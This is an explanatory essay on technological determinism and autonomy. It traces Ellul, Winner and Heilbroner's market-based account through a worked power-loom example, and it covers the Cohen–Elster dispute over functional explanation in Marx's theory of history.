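# Soft technological determinism and the search for a causal mechanism behind technological autonomy

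## What it means to say that technology is out of control, and what a mechanism would have to explain

Technological determinism is the family of claims that technology strongly shapes society, and not only the reverse. Technological autonomy is the claim that technology develops and spreads largely independently of what people collectively want. The historian Merritt Roe Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate over determinism to Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill, society with the industrial capitalist. In the twentieth century, many critics went further and warned that technology had escaped human control altogether. They described this condition at length but were much vaguer about what causes it.

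Suppose a mill owner in a weaving town employs handloom weavers and prefers their cloth. The owner finds power looms noisy and dangerous and wishes nobody had ever built one. Ten years later, the mill is full of them. Saying that technology was out of control only redescribes this outcome. An explanation would have to include what happened to the owner during those ten years.

### Determinism and autonomy are different claims

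Hard determinism, the strongest form of technological determinism, is the view that a society's technology fixes the rest of its arrangements. In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) reduced it to two hypotheses: that the technical base of a society is the fundamental condition affecting all patterns of social life, and that changes in technology are the single most important source of social change. Few thinkers have accepted both without qualification, but the anthropologist Leslie White did. He pictured a culture as three layers, with technology at the bottom, social systems in the middle and philosophies on top, each depending on what was below it.

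The usual objection to technological determinism is that nobody can isolate the cause of social change. Climate, population, religion, markets and political structure all affect how a society changes, and they also affect its tools, so machines for the same job look different in Japan and Italy. Winner thought this was a good reason to doubt the strong hypotheses but not to drop the subject, since railways, electrification and mass communications plainly shaped the way people live.

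Soft determinism is the view that technology pushes and constrains social change without fully determining it, and that society shapes technology in turn. The economist Robert Heilbroner came to hold a version of this view. In a weaving town, a hard determinist would expect power looms to bring wage labour, factory discipline and a class of industrial capitalists. A soft determinist would expect the looms to make it very hard to keep weaving at home between farm chores, but would leave open who owns the machines, how long the working day is and whether children work in the factories.

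Determinism concerns what technology does to a society, while autonomy concerns what governs the technology, and either can hold without the other. If the townspeople foresaw everything that power looms would do to them and voted to install them, the looms might still remake the town completely. That would be strong determinism without autonomy. Looms might instead spread through every town in the country against the wishes of nearly everyone, yet leave each town with much the same families, churches and politics as before. That would be autonomy with very little determinism. The critics' worry requires both, because a society loses control of its direction only if technology shapes it and nobody controls the technology.

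The word "autonomy" comes from moral and political thought, where it means self-government, so applying it to technology can suggest that machines have a will of their own. The political theorist George Kateb mocked the idea that they could develop one. Seymour Melman, a critic of military spending, objected on practical grounds that people may be captives, "but only of other men", and that talk of runaway weapons hides the officials who order them. Winner quoted both and conceded that their objections made a great deal of sense. But technological autonomy requires only that what people want, taken together, has little influence on which technologies arrive, not that machines want anything.

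For the same reason, the historians' standard reply does not show that people control technology. According to Smith, historians who have looked closely at where technologies come from generally find that they are social products and susceptible to democratic control. People surely do make technology, but they can make something without controlling it, as drivers do when they create a traffic jam that none of them chose. Whether a society could take control of its looms depends on what is causing them to spread.

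### What Ellul and Winner asserted

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave the autonomy thesis its most sweeping form. He used *la technique* to mean all the methods, in every field of activity, that people have arrived at rationally and made as efficient as possible for their stage of development. These include double-entry bookkeeping and railway timetables as well as power looms. Ellul held that technique has become autonomous and follows its own laws. He also called it self-augmenting, meaning that it expands endlessly and at a growing pace. In his account, individual inventors act freely, but the process absorbs whatever they contribute.

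Winner made self-augmentation less mysterious by pointing to the people who do the augmenting, thousands of scientists and engineers with ordinary motives. His examples suggest that these motives differ. Robert Oppenheimer told a security board in 1954 that the American hydrogen bomb programme of 1949 had been open to argument because it made little technical sense, but that by 1951 the design was so "technically sweet" that one could not argue. The motive there was the appeal of an elegant solution. When molecular biologists suspended some of their DNA research in 1974 and 1975, part of the discussion was about the possibility that less scrupulous people would soon be able to do the same experiments. That thought could move a scientist who did not find the work attractive. "Self-augmentation" covers both cases, though they would call for quite different remedies.

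A further idea, the technological imperative, concerns what a technology needs once someone has decided to use it. Winner describes technologies as structures that can operate only if their surroundings are rebuilt to suit them. Some of the needs are instrumental, meaning the parts, skills and other machines a device requires to run. Others are economic, such as fuel, materials and labour. Winner takes an example from the economic historian David Landes, in which textile machinery created a demand for steam engines and coal. The engines and machines used up iron, and making iron took more coal. Steam power made factory cities possible, and these needed iron for their mills and sewers. Moving all these goods helped to produce the railway and the steamship, which also needed iron and coal.

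This chain of causes is real and powerful. But Winner was careful to state the imperative as a conditional. If you desire some result and have chosen a means to it, then you must supply everything the means requires. The mill owner does not desire the result, so the need for a steam engine, a coal contract, mechanics and fixed hours only adds to the reasons not to buy power looms. The imperative explains well what happens after the owner buys the first loom, but not why the owner buys it.

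Winner also described what he called reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to match the character of the available means, instead of choosing a tool to suit a goal and judging the result by that goal. His clearest example is school testing in the United States. Machine-scored examinations could record only pencil marks in boxes, so they did not measure writing. Although nobody had decided that writing did not matter, an official of the testing organisation reported teachers as saying that schools would therefore stop valuing it and teachers would stop requiring it.

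In Winner's account, two processes keep this going. People who spend their working lives under standards of speed and output apply those standards to everything else. Institutions also come to frame their decisions so that only questions about means affect the outcome; everyone assumes the ends are well known, so no one examines them. The shift can go further in large systems, because an organisation that depends on many outside suppliers and customers has reason to control them, and its original purpose may then hinder its growth.

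In Winner's account, human wants still shape technology and people still direct it, but their relationship to it is not the one we assume. He cited the economist Jacob Schmookler's evidence that markets had substantially influenced which inventions appeared over many decades, and suggested only that such economic forces may not be decisive. He did not say how one would find out.

Under reverse adaptation, a mill owner who had used the looms for some years would come to measure the mill's success in yards per hour, and would see the hand-woven cloth that once seemed the point of the business as waste. This is a plausible reason why the owner never goes back, but it too assumes that the looms are already installed.

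### Three senses of determinism, and a case that escapes them

Part of the confusion in this literature comes from using "determinism" for several claims. The political scientist Bruce Bimber, in an essay for Smith's volume, distinguished three. On the normative reading, a society is technologically determined when norms such as efficiency and productivity have become detached from its political and ethical values. Much of Ellul's work fits this reading, as does reverse adaptation. On the unintended-consequences reading, the problem is that nobody can foresee what a new technology will do. Winner used the word "drift" for the resulting accumulation of unanticipated effects, which people call progress. The nomological reading (from the Greek for "law") is the strictest. On this reading, technology causes social practices in a law-like way, so that a given set of machines produces a given kind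 of society whatever anyone thinks about it.

Bimber argued that only the nomological claim is both technological and deterministic, and then only if "technology" means physical artefacts. If the word also covers methods of organising production, the supposed cause is already partly social. The other two readings may well be true, but the one based on norms is not technological, because norms are held by people, and the one based on failures of foresight is not deterministic, because such failures are compatible with any number of futures. Bimber applied the nomological standard to Marx and concluded, in *Does Technology Drive History?*, that a theory of history that met it would be implausible. He recommended dropping the language of determinism from debates about technology's social effects.

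Bimber's distinctions are useful, partly because they help identify what remains unexplained. The mill owner does not worship efficiency and predicted from the start what the looms would do to the town. No law of nature obliges anyone to buy a loom, but the looms arrive anyway. If cases like this are common, then technology can be out of control in a sense that does not depend on corrupted values, ignorance or physical necessity, and a mechanism would have to explain how this happens.

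### What counts as a mechanism

Social scientists call the missing item a mechanism, but they disagree on how to define it. In 2001 the political scientist James Mahoney listed 24 definitions. According to the philosopher Petri Ylikoski's *Social Mechanisms*, the shared idea is that a good explanation shows *how* a suggested cause brings about its effect. The social theorist Jon Elster pressed this demand by asking for a continuous chain of links between the two. Here, a mechanism means the chain of causes, down to what people and organisations do, that links a claimed cause to its effect.

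The sociologist James Coleman drew the chain as a diagram with three steps. First, a large-scale condition changes what particular people believe, want or can afford. Those people then act, and finally their actions combine into a new large-scale outcome. Coleman thought social scientists were weakest on the last step, because outcomes are often not the sum of what individuals prefer. The standard demonstration is the economist Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model. Schelling placed two groups of residents on a board and let them move if too few of their neighbours were from their own group. The neighbourhoods could end up highly segregated even though none of the residents favoured segregation. Every step leading to that result can be inspected.

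By contrast, "technology demands it" does not identify whose situation changed, how it changed, why they responded as they did, or how the responses added up. Ylikoski warns that naming a process by its result and calling the name a mechanism only labels a black box. The label can make people feel they have understood something, and it hides the possibility that several different mechanisms produce the same effect. The mill owner may have bought looms because the neighbouring mills had them and sold cloth for less. But a bank may have made them a condition of a loan, the army may have ordered more cloth than hand weavers could supply, or a manager may have wanted to look modern. The owner may even have bought them out of a belief that resistance was useless. This last possibility is a serious one. The historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, quoted at the head of Technology and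 Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), remark that influential people's belief that technology drives history has real consequences, whether or not the belief is true.

The critics sometimes identified a mechanism and then abandoned it. Winner quotes the physicist Werner Heisenberg's observation that nations strong in science and industry became dominant, so other nations had to take up the same activities even where their traditions inclined them otherwise. This account identifies actors, a pressure on them and their response. But Heisenberg then compared the whole development to a biological process beyond human control, a comparison that leaves out the actors.

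### Four questions for any candidate

A mechanism for technological autonomy must be able to produce the outcome under stated conditions. There must also be evidence that it did so in the cases at issue, since several explanations will usually fit. And it must be clear which outcome the mechanism is meant to explain, because "out of control" covers at least four.

A mechanism would have to explain the direction of technical change, such as why engineers developed the looms they did rather than ones that suited cottages or spared weavers' hearing. Ellul's answer was that the most efficient method wins. But efficiency is output per unit of input, and machines rank differently depending on whether the input is labour, coal or money. The mechanism would therefore also have to explain what determines which input people try to save.

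A mechanism would have to explain why people adopt technologies they would rather not adopt. Availability alone does not explain adoption. Hero of Alexandria had a working steam device and a wheeled cart on wooden rails in antiquity, but Winner notes that the steam device remained a toy and the cart was used to wheel gods onto the stage. An account of the mill owner must include a pressure that Hero's contemporaries did not feel.

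A mechanism would have to explain why a technology persists despite resistance. Suppose weavers smash the looms, the town petitions for a ban, and the owner, who never liked the looms, comes to agree. If the looms are still running a generation later, the reason may have nothing to do with why the owner bought them. It may be, for example, that the rival mills have closed by then.

A mechanism would have to explain why institutions adjust to new technology. Schools begin to teach punctuality, courts rewrite employment law, and parishes change how they relieve the poor. The people who make these changes do not make or sell cloth, so pressure on mill owners does not automatically reach them. Some governments determined to industrialise even studied countries that had already done so and reformed their own institutions before the machines arrived.

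## How markets make technology look autonomous: Heilbroner's answer

*Do Machines Make History?* (Heilbroner, 1967), an essay in *Technology and Culture*, is the best-known attempt to explain why machines spread as if no one were directing them. Heilbroner asked whether Marx's line about the hand-mill and the steam-mill had any empirical content. He set aside war, social attitudes and daily life to focus on whether technology determines the socioeconomic order, so that medieval tools brought about feudalism and industrial tools brought about capitalism.

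He divided this into two problems, asking whether technology itself develops in a fixed order and how exactly it shapes social relations. His answers take up most of the essay, but he doesn't describe the mechanism until the last two pages, after qualifying both answers.

### A fixed order of invention

Heilbroner believed that the technical conquest of nature follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance". On this view, a society cannot reach the steam-mill before the hand-mill, or nuclear power before electricity. He limited the claim to the technology of production, in societies that want to develop it. He knew of no empirical studies on the question, so he offered three pieces of evidence that he called suggestive.

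The first was that different people often make the same discovery at about the same time, which he took to mean that inventors work along a well-defined frontier of knowledge. Inventions also arrive in clusters. He quoted S. C. Gilfillan, a writer on the sociology of invention, who had counted 21 basically different means of flying and four ways to make uranium explosive. Gilfillan asked how such groups could form if each invention came about without a cause.

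Clusters like these suggest that invention is not random, but demand would produce them too, since if many people want to fly, they will try many ways of doing it. Heilbroner cited Schmookler, the economist whose evidence on markets and invention Winner also used, in the same footnote. The 21 means of flying also look more like separate routes to the same goal than like a single avenue.

His second piece of evidence was the absence of leaps. Nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500 or trying to extract power from the atom in 1700. This argument is close to circular, because anyone who looks back from a successful machine will find the steps that led to it and will not see the steps towards machines that nobody built. Heilbroner also discounted apparent exceptions. Hero's steam device came many centuries early, but he classed it as an expensive toy and not a technology, and he described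 Charles Babbage's calculator as a machine born too soon. The distinction is sensible, but if premature machines never count as part of the sequence, it cannot contain a leap.

The third was predictability. Heilbroner suggested that many scientists would be willing to make general predictions about technological capability 25 or even 50 years ahead. Their willingness is little evidence that they would be right, and he pointed readers to a catalogue of "chastening mistakes" by earlier forecasters. He also noted that modern forecasts tend to concern broad functions or lines of scientific advance, not particular machines. Even if a broad forecast is correct, such as that people will one day fly, it does not show that technology had to take a particular route to that result.

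Heilbroner had a stronger case for two constraints that would make technologies develop in a certain order. The first is knowledge, since people can hardly build what nobody understands. The second is material competence. Building a steam engine takes some knowledge of how steam expands, but it also takes the ability to cast large iron cylinders accurately, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton had great trouble getting a piston to fit. An industrial technology also needs many industries that can change their products when a key product changes. This requires specialised firms, and specialisation depends on how much capital a society has built up, so the slow accumulation of capital also limits what a society can make.

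One can check the dependence here without looking at the dates, so the reasoning is not circular. A cylinder that leaks badly will not drive a mill in any century. But the constraints only establish what had to exist before the steam-mill, not that the steam-mill had to come next, since accurate iron casting made many other things possible. They also bind pioneers more than those who follow. A country that buys its turbines abroad could have hydroelectric power without a steam age of its own.

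Heilbroner was aware of much of this. He warned that it is easy to mistake what came earlier in a technical sequence for a cause, and he claimed only that a "roughly ordered progression" seemed plausible enough to investigate. In a footnote he conceded that the argument from knowledge pushes the question back to whether science has inherent stages. He thought this possible, at least in broad outline, because science had grown in roughly parallel ways in classical Greece, China, the Arab world and the modern West. Comparing these cases could in principle test the idea, provided they were independent of each other, but he did not do so.

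Even proof that technologies develop in a fixed sequence would explain only why power looms were on sale in 1820 rather than 1620, not why mill owners bought them.

### What machines require of the people who work them

Heilbroner began with a strong claim on the second problem. He wrote that a society's technology imposes a determinate pattern of social relations within production, and that it does so in two ways.

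Heilbroner argued that a technology needs a particular kind of labour force. The hand-mill, his shorthand for late medieval technology in general, needed skilled or semi-skilled craftsmen, who could work at home or in a small workshop at hours that varied with the season. The steam-mill needed semi-skilled or unskilled operatives, who could work only at the factory and only while the machinery was running. Electronics had steadily raised the proportion of skilled attendants, and he expected automation to change the mix of skills again and perhaps drastically reduce working time.

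A technology also needs a particular kind of supervision. The eighteenth-century workshop had a master and his men, the nineteenth-century factory set the men against a manager, and the semi-automated plant of the 1960s was supervised differently from both. Heilbroner argued that as production becomes more intricate, it needs a more complex system of internal controls to keep it working.

Heilbroner did not think this amounted to Marx's claim. The Soviet Union called itself socialist, although its technical base resembled that of old-fashioned capitalism. He remarked that Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written that the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial manager. For the same reason, Heilbroner declined to say whether capitalists or commissars would run the society of the computer, but he thought it "beyond question" that this society would contain technicians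 and bureaucrats.

He also gave two reasons for caution about the influence of machines on work. First, observers tend to credit the machine they can see and overlook other causes. Gilfillan, for example, had mocked engineers for saying that the typewriter brought women into offices, when Japan had women office workers but hardly used typewriters. Second, designers have to allow for the education and cost of the available workers, so a machine reflects the social relations of work as much as it shapes them. These points led him to recommend a "soft determinism", a phrase he took from the philosopher William James.

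Heilbroner's caution about design should go further. In his examples the machine shapes the hierarchy, but those in charge sometimes choose a machine because of the hierarchy that comes with it. The hand-mill may be an example. In *Marx and the Machine* (1984), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie called Marx's aphorism historically inaccurate, citing work by the historian Marc Bloch which suggests that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills. They preferred centralised water-mills, which made it easier to exact dues. If so, the lords already held power and favoured the mill that brought them more income.

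The historian David Noble studied a modern case, numerical control, which runs machine tools from coded instructions. He found that competing methods were equally promising, and that they lost because they left control of production with skilled workers instead of managers and programmers. Promoters of numerical control credited its success to technical and economic superiority, but its first market was the United States Air Force, not producers trying to save money. Once a factory installs such a system, it needs programmers and relies less on the machinist's judgement, as Heilbroner would predict. But that change was part of the reason numerical control was chosen, so the resulting hierarchy was not simply an effect of the technology.

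### Why adoption looks automatic

In the last part of the essay, Heilbroner listed three objections that he had "swept under the rug". They apply to any theory in which technology drives history.

Invention is a social activity that some societies pursue and others do not. Classical China developed great technical skill in some fields but neglected production, and Heilbroner admitted that very little was known about why. Society also influences the direction of technical advance through the rewards it offers. Interchangeable parts were introduced first in France and then independently in England, but did not become established in either country because neither the government nor the market gave them enough support. They succeeded in America, where they had government backing, there were no guild traditions, and labour costs were high. Finally, a new technique has to suit existing institutions.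 Labour-saving machines find few buyers where labour is cheap, mass production needs a mass market, and slavery seems generally to have discouraged the use of machinery.

These objections reduce technology from a prime mover to what Heilbroner called a mediating factor, which both acts on society and is acted on by it. They also allowed him to narrow his question from technology's role in all of history to its role in Western society since about 1700. His answer starts with the market.

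Heilbroner argued that no institution had systematically directed inventive effort towards production before the market system based on private property. Capitalism did this, and it offered ambitious people a way to rise. The steam-mill may have created the industrial capitalist, but it was also the work of the "rising inventor-manufacturer". From the mid-nineteenth century, science provided another, partly independent stimulus.

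Heilbroner's explanation depends on what happened after a technique was invented. Under the market system, commercial considerations largely governed who adopted it and how its effects spread through the economy. Power looms, for example, came into use through thousands of separate financial decisions by owners, lenders and customers, without any collective decision that the country should have them. Technical change therefore seemed like an impersonal force to people living through it. Governments might have softened the disruption, but the prevailing belief in laissez-faire held them back. Heilbroner put "automatic", "force" and "mysteriously" in quotation marks because he was describing how the process looks to the people it affects.

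Heilbroner therefore tied technological determinism to a particular historical period, one of "high capitalism and low socialism", in which societies have released the forces of technical change but have only rudimentary means of guiding them. He thought it would remain an issue until the public had far more control over technology than it did in 1967. Unlike Marx's aphorism, which explains history by technology, his argument ended with a historical explanation of why technology seems so powerful.

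Some of the evidence for this claim comes from societies without a developed market system, where useful techniques often failed to spread. Brian Martin, a scholar of science and technology studies, reviewed the 1994 volume in which Smith reprinted the essay, and thought two of its other chapters were particularly good case studies. Richard Bulliet examined block printing, the harnessing of horses and wheeled transport in Islamic countries before industrialisation, and found that social barriers kept all three out of the mainstream. Peter Perdue compared farming in China, medieval Western Europe and eighteenth-century Russia, and concluded that no single factor, whether technology, population or class structure, could explain how it changed. These cases are strong evidence against a determinism that holds in every age. They support Heilbroner's version less strongly, because they show that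 the availability of a technology was not enough, but not that a market would have made the difference.

His forecast, a further test of his claim about epochs, turned out badly. In 1967 he thought society's surrender to market forces was waning and future pressures would favour organisation and deliberate control. Instead, many governments deregulated and privatised from the late 1970s, and the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. This leaves the claim without a case in which public control grew and the appearance of autonomy faded, though it does not refute the claim, since a period can last longer than expected.

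### The later essay and the economic force field

In "Technological Determinism Revisited", his second essay in Smith's volume, Heilbroner looked for what connects a change in machinery to a change in how people live. His answer was economics, which he described as a force field that imposes an order on human behaviour. When a new loom lowers the cost of weaving, cloth prices, wages and profits all shift, and people change what they do even if they have never seen the loom. A weaver's son looks for other work, and a farmer who used to spin in winter stops. They only have to respond to the new prices, whether or not they understand the technology or approve of it.

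In the 1967 essay, Heilbroner had said that adoption depends on the market. The force field extends this idea to adjustment, which helps explain how a machine in one building can alter the lives of people outside it. But it works only on people who respond to gains and losses in money, and Heilbroner did not think people had behaved this way in every age. According to *Rationality and Ideology in Economics* (2004), an essay in the journal *Social Research*, he held that the idea of rationality behind economic theory is specific to the emergence of capitalism. Together, the two positions support his claim about epochs, because the same loom would have had a weaker effect on people whose work and rents followed custom. They also reduce the part that technology plays, because if a society has to teach its members to follow prices before machines can reorganise it, much of the causal power belongs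 to its economic arrangements.

Readers have disagreed about how far Heilbroner moved between the two essays. Martin described the later one as "backtracking" towards soft determinism, although the 1967 essay already contains both that phrase and the idea. A review of Smith's volume on the blog *The Frailest Thing* instead treats the first essay as representative of nomological determinism, the law-like kind that Bimber thought implausible. This reading is understandable, since the essay's opening pages describe a single avenue and a determinate pattern. But the part that bears on technological autonomy is the later argument about markets, which does not depend on a fixed sequence.

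### What happens to an owner who refuses

Neither the "automatic" market nor the force field fully explains why a mill owner would adopt power looms if he dislikes them and is not seeking a larger profit. Heilbroner wrote that market considerations governed adoption, but he did not say how they affect someone who would rather ignore them.

Marx explains why a reluctant owner's rivals would want machines. In the first volume of *Capital*, he took up John Stuart Mill's doubt that mechanical inventions had lightened anyone's toil, and replied that the aim of machinery under capitalism was never to lighten toil but to cheapen commodities. Cheaper commodities shorten the part of the day in which workers earn their own keep, and so lengthen the part for which the capitalist gives them nothing in return. Rivals who adopt machines for this reason lower the price of cloth, which puts pressure on the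 reluctant owner.

Suppose a yard of cloth woven by hand costs 10 pence to make and sells for 11. A neighbour installs power looms and makes a yard for 7 pence. At first the neighbour still sells it for 11 and earns 4 pence instead of 1. Then other mills copy the neighbour, the supply of cloth grows, and the price drops to 8. The mills with power looms are back to earning a penny a yard, while the owner who kept the hand looms loses 2 pence a yard. That owner can cut the weavers' pay, look for customers who will pay extra for hand-woven cloth, live on savings for a while, close the mill or buy power looms. Buying the looms may well be the owner's least bad option.

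Competitive pressure is the loss an actor suffers by not adopting what its rivals adopt. It completes the chain in Coleman's diagram. A lower price changes what an owner can afford, the owner buys looms, and the extra cloth lowers the price that the next owner faces. Each round creates the conditions for another, which is why the process can seem to run by itself. This is also how all the owners can end up with the same margin as before while having to put up with the noise of the looms.

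The arithmetic depends on conditions that do not always hold. Customers have to see the two cloths as much the same and be able to buy from either mill. The neighbour has to face enough competition to pass the saving on, since a monopolist could keep the price at 11 and put no pressure on the reluctant owner. The hand-loom mill must have no guild, tariff or patron protecting it. Machines also have to be cheaper to run than people are to employ, which is not true everywhere. If weavers would work for half the wage, hand looms might be cheaper. Buyers have to care about cost too, and the Air Force did not when it created the market for numerical control. Martin complained that Smith's volume overemphasised the market and included little about how the state directs technology. The complaint also applies to Heilbroner's explanation, even though he mentioned government support for interchangeable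 parts.

In this example, power looms spread against the wishes of the owners and weavers, but they gave buyers the cheap cloth they wanted. The market did not respond to buyers' other wishes, such as a quiet town or work for their neighbours, because no single purchase could secure these. A shopper who pays 11 pence for hand-woven cloth spends 3 pence more than necessary and saves nobody's job. The claim of technological autonomy must therefore be narrowed, but it still holds for outcomes that people can obtain only by acting together.

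### Why he included a socialism that minimises costs

Heilbroner wrote that technology takes on the same significance under "a socialism based on maximizing production or minimizing costs" as it does under capitalism. This is puzzling, because he had just traced the automatic quality of technical change to the market, and such a socialist economy may have no competing firms.

The obvious reason for Heilbroner to include socialism was the Soviet Union. He thought, on what he admitted was superficial evidence, that similar technologies were producing similar social phenomena in Russia and America. A theory that relied on private property and free prices alone could not have covered both. But including socialism changes the mechanism. If the weaving mill belongs to a ministry that sets a target of so many yards at no more than 8 pence each, a manager who keeps the hand looms will miss the target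 and may lose the post. The manager is in much the same position as the reluctant owner, although no other mill is threatening to take the customers.

In both cases, the person running the mill cannot change the standard of cost or output. In a market, rivals set the standard without meaning to, and nobody has the authority to relax it. In the planned economy, the ministry could raise the cost limit to 10 pence if it decided that handloom weaving was worth keeping. Technical change may seem equally beyond control to the workers in both systems, but only in the market is it also beyond the control of the people at the top. To treat the systems as equivalent, Heilbroner would have needed to show that planners could not relax their targets either. Military rivalry with the West might be one reason they couldn't, but he had set war aside at the start.

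The socialist case also bears on his remedy, because public ownership alone would not give people control over technology. A public body that took over the mills but still aimed to make cloth as cheaply as possible would install the same looms. To choose differently, it would have to accept more expensive cloth for the sake of another goal and keep cheaper cloth from elsewhere out of the town's market. Otherwise its mills would face the same price of 8 pence that defeated the owner.

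## Can effects explain causes? The dispute over Marx's productive forces

The price of cloth explains why a reluctant mill owner buys power looms, but only in a town that already has private mills, wage workers and customers who are free to buy elsewhere. Heilbroner took those arrangements as his starting point. Marx went further and claimed that societies have such arrangements because the arrangements suit the technology of the time. If he was right, technology also brings about the market itself.

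The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended this claim in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), and his defence started a dispute about whether a thing's effects can explain why it exists. The dispute matters beyond the study of Marx, since people use the same kind of explanation when they say that schools teach punctuality because factories need punctual workers.

### What Cohen took Marx to mean

Cohen summarised his reading in an essay that the economist John Roemer (1986) reprinted in *Analytical Marxism*. The productive forces are what people use to produce things. They include means of production, such as tools, machines, raw materials and buildings, and labour power, meaning workers' strength, skill and technical knowledge. Cohen measured a society's productive power by how little labour it takes to meet its workers' basic physical needs. The less labour this takes, the larger the possible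 surplus.

Relations of production are the powers that people have, or lack, over the productive forces. A slave controls neither their own labour nor the tools they use, and a serf partly controls both. A wage worker controls their own labour but not the means of production, while an independent producer controls both. In the weaving town, the power loom is a productive force. When a weaver who owned a hand loom takes a job working a loom the mill owns, the relations of production change. A society's relations of production together make up its economic structure.

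Cohen attributed two main theses to Marx. The development thesis is that the productive forces tend to grow throughout history. The primacy thesis is that their level of development explains a society's economic structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analytical Marxism* (2022) lists the four stages Cohen derived from them. Without a surplus, nobody can live off other people's labour, so there are no classes. A small surplus can support slave owners or feudal lords, and a larger one can support capitalism. A massive surplus would make a modern classless society possible.

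This seems to leave little room for the class struggle that Marx and Engels put at the centre of history. Cohen accepted that class struggle brings about the great changes in economic structure, but he thought the productive forces determine who wins in the long run, because the class best able to develop them prevails. On this view, the weavers might win a strike or even hold the mills for a year, but they could not keep an arrangement that held back production.

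### Why Cohen needed functional explanation

Relations of production also affect the productive forces. Competing mill owners have a strong reason to buy better looms, while a serf whose lord takes any extra grain has little reason to improve the plough. Marx often stressed this. But if capitalism causes machinery to improve, it is hard to see how machinery can explain capitalism. If each simply affects the other, neither has primacy.

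Cohen's solution was functional explanation, in which a thing's effects explain why it exists or lasts. His standard example was that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones make it easier to fly. In the same way, he argued, capitalist relations exist because they make productive power grow. The influence of relations on forces is then part of the explanation rather than an objection to it.

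Cohen meant that an event occurs because the situation is one in which an event of that type *would* have a certain effect. This avoids explaining an earlier event by a later one, as we would if we said that capitalism arose because productivity later rose. Suppose that in 1780 wage workers gathered in a mill would have got more out of the new machines than families in cottages could. That was true before the mills were built, so it could help explain why people built them.

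The argument for primacy then has two premises: the level of productive power determines which relations would raise it further, and relations that would raise it come to exist because they would do so. The level of productive power therefore explains the relations. Cohen pointed out that the second premise alone does not establish the primacy of the productive forces. If a society's dominant ideology determined which relations would raise productivity, the ideology would be the underlying cause.

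Cohen explained law in the same way. A mill owner controls the mill partly because the courts will evict anyone who tries to take it over, and Cohen agreed that law creates economic power in this way. But he added that the law has the content it has because it helps to sustain an economic structure of that kind. If he is right, this would explain why courts and parishes adjust to machines that they neither make nor sell.

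Cohen held that an institution can be useful without existing because it is useful. He imagined ten communities close to collapse because they lack a religion. A prophet visits them, and only one community accepts his teaching. It survives and the other nine perish. The surviving community needed a religion, but its members converted because they liked the prophet's looks. Showing that an institution is useful is therefore only a first step toward explaining it, and Cohen complained that many Marxists stopped there.

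### Elster's feedback loop

Elster, who wanted social scientists to give a continuous chain of links between cause and effect, thought that Cohen's theory lacked one. In his writing of the late 1970s and early 1980s, he set out five conditions that must hold before an institution's effects can explain it:

- The institution really has the effect.
- The effect benefits some group.
- The people who keep the institution going do not intend the effect.
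- The group that benefits does not recognise that the institution causes the benefit.
- The effect helps to maintain the institution, through a chain of causes that passes through the group.

The conditions about intention and recognition separate functional explanations from ordinary ones. If mill owners pay for a school because they want punctual workers, their wishes explain the school, and there is no puzzle about effects explaining causes. The last condition, the feedback loop, is the most important because without it the benefit could be an accident, as it was in Cohen's story of the prophet.

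Elster did accept one social case. Suppose that, out of habit, some mill owners oil their looms every morning and others once a week. The mills that oil daily have fewer breakdowns and earn more, and in bad years the others go bankrupt. After 20 years, nearly all the surviving mills oil their looms every morning. The habit is common because it is profitable, even if none of the owners know this. Williams (2004), in *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9 Functional Explanation*, a set of seminar comments with replies from the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, quotes Elster as writing in 1982 that "there can be no objection" to explaining market behaviour this way.

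Real markets may not work this way. In his essay in Roemer's collection, Elster referred readers to the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter for a rebuttal of the idea that firms literally evolve as some survive and others fail. He accepted the form of the explanation but left its accuracy to be tested. He also doubted that it would apply to many other institutions, because their surroundings usually change faster than they can adapt. The oiling of looms also differs from the case of the reluctant owner, who bought power looms to avoid a loss after the price of cloth fell to 8 pence. The owner's reasons explain that purchase, so it needs no functional explanation.

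Elster used the direction of technical change to show what goes wrong when the loop is missing. Some Marxists had argued that when wages rise, inventions tend to save labour because this reduces the demand for workers and holds wages down, which benefits capital. Elster replied that capital cannot perceive or act as a single agent. There are only many separate capitalists, and nobody had suggested that they meet to decide what engineers should invent. A single mill owner who paid for labour-saving research would hardly affect the national wage, so the benefit to owners as a class gives none of them a reason to fund it.

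Elster thought the usual explanation from economists, that each firm looks for labour-saving inventions when wages rise, was no better. The economist W. E. G. Salter had objected that a firm would first replace workers with machines it could already buy, and would then gain as much from saving a pound on coal as from saving a pound on wages. Elster mentioned several causes that might explain the labour-saving trend instead. One, suggested by the economic historian Paul David, was that higher wages push firms towards methods that use a lot of machinery, and that these methods improve faster. Technology would then develop in a labour-saving direction without anyone intending it.

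Cohen thought a functional explanation could be justified without a known feedback loop if a general law supported it. Suppose factories grow large in industries where size lowers costs and stay small in others. It would then be reasonable to think that factories are large because size lowers costs, even before finding out whether managers planned the growth or small firms went bankrupt.

Elster came to think that this was hard to fault in principle, but he showed how such a law can mislead. His example came from the historian Paul Veyne, who argued that the subjects of ancient rulers resigned themselves to their position because resignation made it easier to bear. This happened where inequality was severe, which was also where resignation was most useful to the rulers. Resignation therefore appeared whenever it would benefit them. But the benefit did not explain the resignation, since severe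 inequality caused both the resignation and its usefulness to the rulers.

### Whether Darwin's example helps

Cohen replied that Elster was asking for too much. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, he argued that nineteenth-century Darwinians already had an excellent explanation of birds' hollow bones, which genetics later improved. The Marxist theory of history might be at a similar stage. Cohen compared its defenders to a child who knows that a match lit because someone struck it but, knowing nothing about friction or oxygen, can't explain how striking it produced a flame.

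Cohen was right that people can know a cause before they know the mechanism, but Darwin was in a much better position than he was. Darwin did not know how parents pass traits on to their offspring, but he knew that offspring resemble their parents, that individuals vary, and that those better suited to their surroundings tend to leave more descendants. These facts make up a feedback loop, and genetics explained one link in it. Cohen was missing the loop itself. He more or less conceded this in Roemer's collection, where he wrote that Darwin had given an excellent account of how the usefulness of hollow bones explains them, and that nobody had given a good one for economic structures.

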